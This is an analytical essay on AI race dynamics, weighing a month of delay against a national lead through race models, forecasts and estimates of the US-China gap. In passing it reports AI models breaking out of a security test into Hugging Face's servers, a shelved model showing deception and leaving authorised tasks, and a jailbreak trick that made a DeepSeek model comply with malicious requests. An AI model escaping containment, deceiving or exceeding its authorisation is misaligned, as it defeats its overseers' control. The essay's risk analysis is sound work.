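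Caring less about the distant future lengthens the wait in the simple model. Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens it, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. If nearly complete AI made the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build bioweapons, waiting would do more harm. A medical breakthrough without superintelligence would make waiting less harmful.

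Bostrom considers only people who already exist. In his introductory note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he set aside how to minimise existential risk and that there are other important factors. Extinction is a much greater loss if future generations also count, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile from that perspective. Even then, the best delay is finite, because other threats to humanity continue. Binder weighed those threats against the risk of deploying AI and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

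The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for acceleration, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter in the online discussion of the paper expected people to quote its surgery metaphor in favour of speed, although the calculation assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't necessarily endorse the paper's perspective all things considered, but that it could be one component of a more plausible view. That seems fair, because the perspective identifies a harm from delay that supporters of delay have to consider, though the harm is small if they are right about the danger.

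### Is it better to wait for stronger models?

Safety researchers can't yet study the systems that will matter most, because those systems don't exist. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once they do, because researchers could examine the real system under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. He expects progress to be fastest in the first weeks or months and to slow over the following year or so. In many of his scenarios, it is best to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

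This is an argument against delaying early and for saving some lead for a later pause. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the front-runner uses up its own lead to take it, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He also warns that pausing before people see the need might make them less willing to pause again.

Gan tested how timing affects a twelve-month pause in which research compute moves to safety. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, but early knowledge stays fully useful, the best time to pause is still the start. If half of what researchers learn also becomes useless as AI advances, the best time moves to month 9.2. Pausing then lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start, so most of the benefit in this example comes from pausing at all rather than from waiting for better models.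 Anyone planning a late pause also needs to be confident that the developer will stop at a time when capability is rising faster every month.

The AI Futures Project puts more weight on late delay than Gan does, but its members are confident that aggressive pacing should start at roughly the Automated Coder milestone. Some think starting now would clearly be good in expectation, while others think it would be neutral or weakly good. So even people very worried about losing control may value a month of delay today much less than a month after that milestone.

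### Institutions and forecasts

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that how fast the effects arrive will depend more on human and organisational change. If they are right, delaying the first very capable system by a month might delay its effects by much less than a month, and changing institutions could achieve more than changing when the system arrives. They urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

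The argument made by Kapoor and his colleagues is strongest for harms that require people to adopt AI widely, such as mass unemployment. It is less reassuring about a system that escapes while its developer is still using it for research, since this could happen before most organisations have adopted AI. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. Their view still raises a problem for supporters of delay, because governments that don't use the months they have now may not use extra months either.

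The value of a month today also depends on how soon the dangerous period might start. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, all the contributing forecasters thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down substantially. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, asked about the broader milestone of AI that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it comes this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent forecasting record, said 2047.

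One more month adds about 8% to the time left to prepare if the dangerous systems arrive at the end of 2027, but less than half a percent if they arrive in 2050. With a 2050 arrival, today's researchers also know much less about what they are preparing for. A forecaster who expects the systems in 2050 could therefore agree with every number in Gan's model and still give up a month of delay today for a small benefit.

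## Why might it matter most which bloc is ahead?

Developers who keep control of a powerful AI system could use it to win wars, watch a whole population or break into another country's power grid. People who expect developers to keep control therefore tend to care most about who those developers are and which government they answer to.

American officials have often argued that it matters which country leads in AI. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan claims that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Vice President JD Vance worried that if America paused for safety, its people might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States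 set the global standard" (quoted in Transformer).

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives the fullest recent version of the argument and describes two ways the competition might look in 2028. Anthropic builds frontier models and competes with Chinese companies, so it would benefit from the policies it recommends.

In the first scenario, Washington has tightened its chip controls and made distillation much harder. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so when an American company releases a model with major new abilities, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the interval to set rules for AI and secure their software. Other countries want access to the best models, so they join the American side, which strengthens the lead.

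In the second scenario, Washington does little and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China deploys AI in its economy and army faster than America does. Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries, running cheap, adequate models, and the Communist Party gains influence there.

Anthropic gives several reasons to fear the second scenario. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, which has limited how much they could repress. AI could remove that limit. Security agencies in Xinjiang already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and China exports such tools to other autocracies. China's army is also buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and Anthropic expects new military abilities to be deployed within weeks of their discovery.

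Anthropic's most concrete example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software flaws and chain them into attacks. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used the flaws before American defenders knew about them.

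This cyber argument holds even if the lead is only a few months, provided that defenders use the time. The wider argument holds only if the lead lasts until it matters, is large enough to change what one bloc can do to the other, and the leader's government uses it better than the follower's would. Someone who gives each of these three conditions a 60% chance, independently of the others, should give all three together only about 22%.

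### Would a lead last?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case for a lasting lead in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He predicted that if China couldn't get millions of advanced chips, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least temporarily. He was unsure how long this would last, but thought a temporary lead might become durable because AI can help build better AI. He didn't expect parity to be stable, because China has a large industrial base and could put more of its talent and money into military uses.

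Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, think knowledge about AI leaks too easily for a lead to last. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it kept the method secret. But the release showed rivals that the approach worked, and DeepSeek matched it four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads have lasted for decades, for example in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, whereas ideas about AI spread through papers, products and departing staff. They also expect self-improving AI to run into shortages of hardware and electricity, which would give a follower time to catch up.

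Their counterexample partly supports Amodei, because the machines that have been so hard to copy make AI chips. A lead in chips may last much longer than a lead in ideas. But Anthropic and its critics agree that the competition has no finish line, so a month of lead gained now is valuable only if the leader still has it when the important systems arrive, or has used it by then to create something that lasts, such as secure software or an alliance.

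### Would a lead decide anything?

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Those armies are about five centuries apart, so the comparison requires AI to make military technology advance more than 150 times faster than usual. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a forecast of a century of technological progress in a decade, which is ten times the usual speed. At that rate, a three-year lead would be worth thirty ordinary years, as if the Marines of 1945 were fighting an army from 1915. The Marines would probably still win easily.

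An eight-month lead would amount to less than seven years of progress at the ordinary pace, which might not be enough against a country with nuclear weapons. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems aren't networked, so hackers couldn't easily disable them. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. How decisive a few months would be depends heavily on how much AI speeds up everything else, including the construction of weapons.

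In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes the same point about drones, which need minerals, factories, energy and trained units as well as a good model. He also asks what a country is supposed to lead in, since America might have the best model for mathematics while China has AI in more factories, schools and hospitals.

Anthropic accepts part of this objection. It considers having the most capable models the most important part of the competition, but adds that a country could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more widely. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, went further and defined winning as the world running on American technology.

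If adopting AI widely matters more than having the most advanced models, concerns about total speed and relative lead conflict less. A government could help its hospitals, factories and army use existing models without bringing the next generation much closer, although the extra sales would pay for some research. Counting the months between the blocs' best models would then be the wrong way to measure which bloc is ahead.

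### Is China racing?

Transformer questions the motives of companies that talk of an AI race, and it also doubts that China is in one. It reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The government also hasn't gathered the country's compute in one place, as a serious national project would require.

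In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought China didn't appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Chinese companies may be changing faster than their government. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea".

If China isn't racing, the American lead is safer than it looks, and extending it by a month is worth less. Talk of a race could also turn China into a rival. The White House's Action Plan announces a race for "global dominance" in its first line. When it was published, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that the plan made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

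### Who would hold the power?

An American lead could give the president or one company a great deal of power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei himself fears that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, stop agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk for surveillance, and spread power more widely within AI companies. In an earlier essay, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wanted democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

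An American lead is much less attractive if these limits fail, and the US government may not want them. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, wrote of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting Amodei have so much influence over the rules when his company is winning the commercial race.

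Other critics doubt that the world divides neatly into two blocs. Current Affairs calls Amodei's picture of democracies fighting autocracies "childlike" and "Manichean". In *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important*, a 404 Media writer would prefer an American AI dystopia to a Chinese one if forced to choose, but thinks there are other options.

There is good evidence that the Chinese government represses its own citizens more than the American government does. There is much less evidence about how either would behave with overwhelming power over everyone else, because neither has ever had it. Someone who fears any government in that position may value the first few months of an American lead but consider a lead of several years dangerous. For this person, $r$ falls as the lead grows and eventually becomes negative.

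### Could a lead start a war?

If one country seemed about to gain permanent superiority, its rival might act before that happened. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or sabotage American AI development if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. Arbel and Tokson describe a milder version of this danger, the security dilemma, in which each side invests to protect itself, the other sees a threat and invests more, and both end up less safe.

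Rendall and colleagues take the danger seriously but give reasons to doubt that a government would start a war over it. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's AI programme, and a nuclear power seems unlikely to attack another over something that looks harmless. They think an attack becomes likelier if the other side's AI is visibly improving itself very fast. AI capabilities are also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might go into a crisis expecting to win.

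The risk of provoking a rival bloc is thus a stronger objection to seeking a decisive lead than to keeping a modest one. A policy's announced purpose also matters, because the same chip controls will look more threatening if officials describe them as a route to dominance.

### How the lead looks from Beijing and elsewhere

In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an unusually direct warning about AI. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan added that no country could handle such risks alone.

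*携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* ("Building a fair and reasonable system of global AI governance together"), published on Qiushi's website (求是网, 2026), treats the attempt to keep a lead as part of the problem. It accuses unnamed "individual countries" of repeatedly imposing export controls and of forming exclusive clubs that bypass the United Nations. It argues that this has widened the gap between rich and poor countries and eroded trust between the major powers, which makes it harder to cooperate on military AI or assess risks together. It proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, to build trust. It also opposes putting one country's security above that of others and calls for AI to stay under human control at all times.

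These writers also do not regard America as the safer leader. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI slips out of control?"), discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong blames an American approach that leaves AI to the market and gives little attention to safety. Zhou Li (周力, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), also questions how long America's lead will last. Zhou sees the gap at the frontier narrowing and contrasts cheap Chinese open-weight models with closed American ones.

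China would gain if America relaxed its export controls, so it has an interest in this argument, just as Anthropic has an interest in the opposite one. The warning about human survival is harder to explain as bargaining. However, jacquesthibs notes that the Qiushi essay doesn't call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen a few days after the essay appeared. Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short official record adds little detail. Neither side reported any agreement about who should lead.

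Countries without frontier companies have other worries. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the British think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) takes Anthropic's safety warnings seriously but doesn't want them to become a pretext for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. To address the problem of legitimacy, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among members, deny them to adversaries and gradually admit anyone who met its standards. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* replies that, because the most dangerous systems threaten everyone, the power to restrict them should belong to a body with wider legitimacy, working with the United Nations. A country that has to buy its AI from abroad may also be better off with two close competitors than with one dominant supplier.

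### Why the difficulty of alignment matters so much

In his argument about China, Amodei assumes that powerful AI will do what its owners want. Bauschard sees a contradiction, since Amodei also warns in the same essay that AI could escape human control. Amodei (2026) states the assumption openly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He believes people can build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

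An invented example shows how much this belief matters. Clara and Dev both score losing control of AI at minus 100 points and China being in charge of controllable AI at minus 30. They also agree that America has a 90% chance of getting there first, and that another month of lead would raise that by 3 percentage points. But Clara thinks there is a 5% chance of losing control, and Dev thinks there is a 75% chance. Both use the earlier estimates from Gan's model of how much a month of delay would help, which are 0.4 percentage points at Clara's level of risk and 3 percentage points at Dev's.

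| | Clara (5% risk) | Dev (75% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a month of lead | 0.86 points | 0.23 points |
| Value of a month of delay | 0.39 points | 2.91 points |
| Months of delay worth one month of lead ($r$) | 2.2 | 0.08 |

Dev values lead less than Clara does because he thinks it will probably make no difference who is ahead, and he values delay more because he sees more risk to reduce. Clara would give up more than two months of delay for a month of lead, while Dev would give up about two days. So in the earlier table of invented policies, Clara should welcome researchers moving to the leader and oppose a rule that slows only the leader, and Dev should do the opposite. They have exactly the same values, so evidence about alignment could settle their disagreement.

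Clara's $r$ still depends on her values. If she didn't care which government was in charge, it would be zero however easy alignment was. Her preference for lead would also disappear if each extra month raised the chance of a 50-point loss from war by about 1.7 percentage points.

Someone who thinks alignment is fairly hard can also care about lead, if they think one side is more careful. Bauschard quotes Amodei, who expects Chinese projects to run alignment risks that American companies are preventing. Suppose the chance of losing control is 5% if America is first and 25% if China is. If a month of lead makes America 3 percentage points more likely to be first, it lowers the risk by 0.6 percentage points, a larger reduction than Clara expects from a month of delay.

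The evidence for such a difference is mixed. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common trick to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But these figures mostly concern transparency and misuse. A model that refuses to help criminals can still escape its developer's control, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were American.

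## Does a larger lead make the leader more careful?

In the earlier example, Dev thinks there is a 75% chance of losing control of AI, and he would give up only about two days of delay for another month of American lead. His calculation leaves out one way a lead might help. A company far ahead of its rivals can spend months testing a model, or put off training the next one, and still finish first, while a company with a rival close behind could lose first place by doing the same. If leaders use the extra time for safety, a longer lead makes catastrophe less likely, and Dev should want one even though he thinks it hardly matters who wins.

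### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this idea into a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, $c$, and chooses a safety level, $s$, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

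A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the team's *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses a safety level of $s_L$, the follower can win only by going slightly below $s_L - \Delta$. Winning that way is worth about $s_L - \Delta$ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s_L$. The leader can add precautions until these two values are equal, which gives

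$$s_L = \frac{\Delta}{e},$$

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took any more care, the follower would cut corners and overtake it. With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 25%, so the chance of disaster is 75%. A lead of 0.4 lowers that chance to 50%, and a lead of 0.8 lowers it to zero. Any lead beyond 0.8 adds no safety.

To put this in months, suppose complete safety would slow a team down by 40 months and the leader is eight months ahead. Its lead is then 8/40, or 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 75%, which matches Dev's estimate. One more month of lead would lower the risk by about 3.1 percentage points, close to the 3 points Dev expects from a month of delay. Adding this benefit to his calculation raises his $r$ from 0.08 to about 1.1, so he would narrowly oppose a rule that slows only the leader, which he strongly supported before.

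The 40-month figure is invented, and the calculation combines two very different models. But it shows that the value of a lead depends heavily on whether leaders use their slack for safety. If they do, even someone who expects humans to lose control of AI could value a lead about as much as a delay.

The risk in the model also depends on enmity, the number of teams and what they know. In the table, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and the percentages follow from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. When $\mu$ is large, differences in capability matter more than cutting corners.

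| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, $\mu = 1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, $\mu = 2$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, $\mu = 2$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, $\mu = 2$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team is safest when it can't tell whether it is ahead, because it then has less reason to think that cutting corners would change the result. Extra teams usually increase the danger because they make a close race more likely. With five teams, the expected gap between the best two is half as large as with two teams.

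### Luck and frustrated followers

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so a team's chance of winning rises gradually with its score. They call the rate of this rise decisiveness. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners barely improves a team's chances, so teams take more care. When it is extremely high, the results match Armstrong and colleagues' results.

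The table below compares the two versions for two teams with an enmity of 0.9. The last column comes from solving the equations of Emery-Xu and colleagues with a decisiveness of 5. At that value, a team whose score is 0.4 higher wins 88% of the time.

| Lead | Chance of disaster without luck | Chance of disaster with luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 56% |
| 0.4 | 56% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 22% |

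Luck makes a close race safer, so there is less danger for a short lead to remove. It also makes a long lead less reassuring, because a less careful follower can still win. With a lead of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 91%, but the follower chooses only 35% and wins 23% of the time. Those wins account for about two thirds of the remaining risk.

A lead also achieves less if the loser can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled this case by letting both sides run dangerous tests before the race ends. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so both take less care. AI development probably resembles this case, because an American company can't stop a Chinese model from escaping by delaying its own.

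*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) identifies conditions in which a gap is more dangerous than a tie. In its model, two states gradually learn about a technology, and in each period they choose whether to deploy it or wait until they understand it better. A follower that waits will probably lose, but one that deploys immediately has to use something at the limit of its knowledge. In one example, doing so has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If the follower catches up first, it can deploy something equally capable with only a 1% chance of disaster, because it understands the technology better.

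The follower gambles on its crude technology if it badly wants to avoid losing and the technology has a decent chance of working. The leader may then hurry as well, to win before the follower causes a disaster. If the follower cares less about losing, or has little chance of winning, it waits, and the gap is safer than a tie. The risk is often lowest when the follower is hopelessly behind.

When enmity is high, risk could therefore rise as a small lead opens and fall again once the follower gives up. Adding three months to an American lead might make China more reckless or persuade it to stop racing, depending on how long the lead already is and what Chinese developers think they can still achieve. Stafford and colleagues think it may be more effective for outsiders to reduce enmity or discourage both sides from deploying the technology than to try to widen or narrow the lead.

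A long lead might also make an agreement harder to reach. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, studied pacts in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being first is very valuable, the two rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is within certain bounds.

### Rivals at home

Unless a government steps in, companies decide how carefully to test their models. The leading American company may have a much smaller lead over another American company than over any Chinese one.

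Suppose again that complete safety would delay the leader by 40 months, the nearest Chinese company is eight months behind and the enmity towards it is 0.8. The leader could choose a safety level of up to 25% without tempting the Chinese company to overtake it. If we add an American rival one month behind, with an enmity of only 0.3, the leader could choose a safety level of at most $(1/40)/0.3$, or about 8%. Another month of lead over China would then add no safety, and Dev could go back to his original $r$ of 0.08. The lead over China would limit the leader's safety level only if enmity between the American companies fell below 0.1.

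Gan also worked out why his three competing companies finish so much sooner than they would under a common limit on research. They race partly because finishing early improves their chance of winning a commercial prize, and partly because they ignore the harm to other companies when their own research makes a catastrophe more likely. The table shows what happens when Gan removes each of these causes. The 37-month figure comes from his equations.

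| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each company counts all the hazard it adds, but speed still helps win the prize | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't help win the prize, but companies ignore harm to others | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common limit on research | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

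Removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common limit if it is done first. If companies already count all the hazard they add, it closes only 39% of the original gap, which makes the average 65%. The two motives reinforce each other, because a company that counts only a third of the harm needs a much smaller reward to justify going faster. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%.

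These shares depend heavily on how Gan set up the model. He chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would use half their compute for capability research. With a weaker contest, they would race less. The companies are also identical, so the model can't show what one of them would do with a lead. It better explains why a national lead might not make companies careful. At the same contest strength, two companies would finish in about 28 months with a 53% risk, while four would finish in under 15 months with an 81% risk.

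*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, supports the same concern. As Gan summarises it, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. Gan's model differs in that each new company brings its own compute.

One company can't easily fix this alone. When one of Gan's three companies slows to the coordinated pace, the others reduce their research from 50% of compute to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction that a common limit would achieve.

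Very high risk might restrain companies even without a rule. Gan also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the danger of a disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Holding back is harder for them when they can't see each other's capabilities. This differs from the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where knowing everything often makes a race worse. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep making choices over time, so each can respond if it sees the other speed up.

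Companies could also make losing less painful. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a profit-sharing pledge to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Every company promises to give away a share $\tau$ of the winner's profits. If companies value success at $1-d$ when all the profits go to the chosen causes, their effective enmity becomes

$$e' = e\,\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}.$$

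In the example with two American companies, if $d$ is 0.4 and the pledge is 80%, their enmity falls from 0.3 to about 0.09. That is low enough for the leader to use its lead over China for safety, so a pledge could make the existing lead more useful without lengthening it. But companies would have to trust the winner to pay, and a company with extremely powerful AI might be hard to sue.

### An experiment with people

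All these models assume that people respond sensibly to incentives. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They analysed the choices of 338 of the participants they recruited online.

Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won a prize worth £2, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe might lose all their earnings from the race. This risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

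After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but those two groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. The 10% group, which they added later, differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation. Participants' willingness to take risks in a separate gamble didn't predict their choices in the race.

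The claim about falling behind comes from an unplanned analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first choice (p = 0.11). In a simpler analysis that didn't separate cases by the previous choices, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though this could have been chance. Choosing Unsafe also puts players ahead, which makes it hard to tell how being ahead changes their behaviour.

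The evidence that players copied each other was much stronger. If an opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do the same were more than twice as high. This suggests that a leader's caution may depend more on its rival's behavior than on the size of its lead, although Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their analysis doesn't establish cause and effect.

The experiment is weak evidence of how governments would behave. Players spent about twenty minutes competing for a few pounds and could see exactly how far ahead they were. More importantly, a setback hurt only the winner, so players who fell behind had no reason to fear the leader's recklessness, whereas a country losing an AI race would have good reason to.

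### What leaders have done with a lead

During the Second World War, American scientists began work on the atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany would build one first. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. But Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues, noted that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become apparent.

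The missile race of the 1950s is similar. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. In 1961, it learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case to show how a false belief about being behind can cause a dangerous race. But by 1965, the United States had built more than 1,000 missiles. Building more missiles isn't the same as skipping safety tests, but the US government evidently didn't treat a tenfold lead as a reason to slow down.

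AI companies have sometimes held back models without a comfortable lead. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release that October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters relayed, the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. On this account, safety findings drove the decision, even though OpenAI had close American competitors that might have gained from the delay.

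The cancelled release is evidence against the most pessimistic race models, in which a company with a close rival takes almost no care. But the company gave up fairly little. The delay was short, because a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), and customers might not have wanted a deceptive model anyway. A company can also keep using an unreleased model to help build the next one, so cancelling a release needn't slow research. Those who favor a longer lead hope the leading company would stop developing more capable systems for months while its rivals caught up, which would be a far larger sacrifice than cancelling one release.

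## How large is the American lead, and how long a pause would it buy?

How long a leading country could pause its research depends on how far ahead it is. Estimates of the American lead published in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to about nine months. Some of that spread reflects real uncertainty, but much of it comes from people measuring different things.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure the gap between the two countries, it finds when an American model first scored as high as a given Chinese one. In its data, which run to December 2025, every frontier model since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

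The American government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got a similar answer in spring 2026. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated so far, and put it about eight months behind. The method comes from the scoring of school exams. A model with ability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $d$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-d)}},$$

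and CAISI looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek's model came out close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only about two months. CAISI's estimate differs because it used different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. A developer can train for a public test, or report only the tests on which its model does well. CAISI works for one of the competing governments, but it chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that developers couldn't have practised on, so its estimate deserves more weight.

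Gaps in percentage points can also understate a lead. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a gap of just 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. When two models both answer more than 90% of the questions correctly, few questions remain to separate them, even if one is much better at harder work.

### One model, several gaps

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model that beat the best public American models at building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted it with estimates of a six-to-12-month American lead, which had reassured American policymakers. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that the gap had shrunk to weeks, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

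The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated K3's gap in several ways in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* One method used the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), on which K3 scored 13 points higher than Moonshot's previous model.

| How to measure K3's gap | Months |
|---|---|
| Time since an American model had the same score, Artificial Analysis index | about 1.5 |
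| Time since an American model had the same score, Epoch index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Distance between the American and Chinese trend lines, Epoch index | 6.1 |
| Time from the release of Claude Mythos Preview until the Chinese trend reaches its score, Epoch index | 11 |

Short coding problems and tasks for AI agents make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese models are good at both. Epoch's index also takes into account how hard each benchmark is. Moonshot's own comparison was even more favorable to K3, which beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks. However, none of the 35 tested cyberattacks, very long documents or advanced mathematics.

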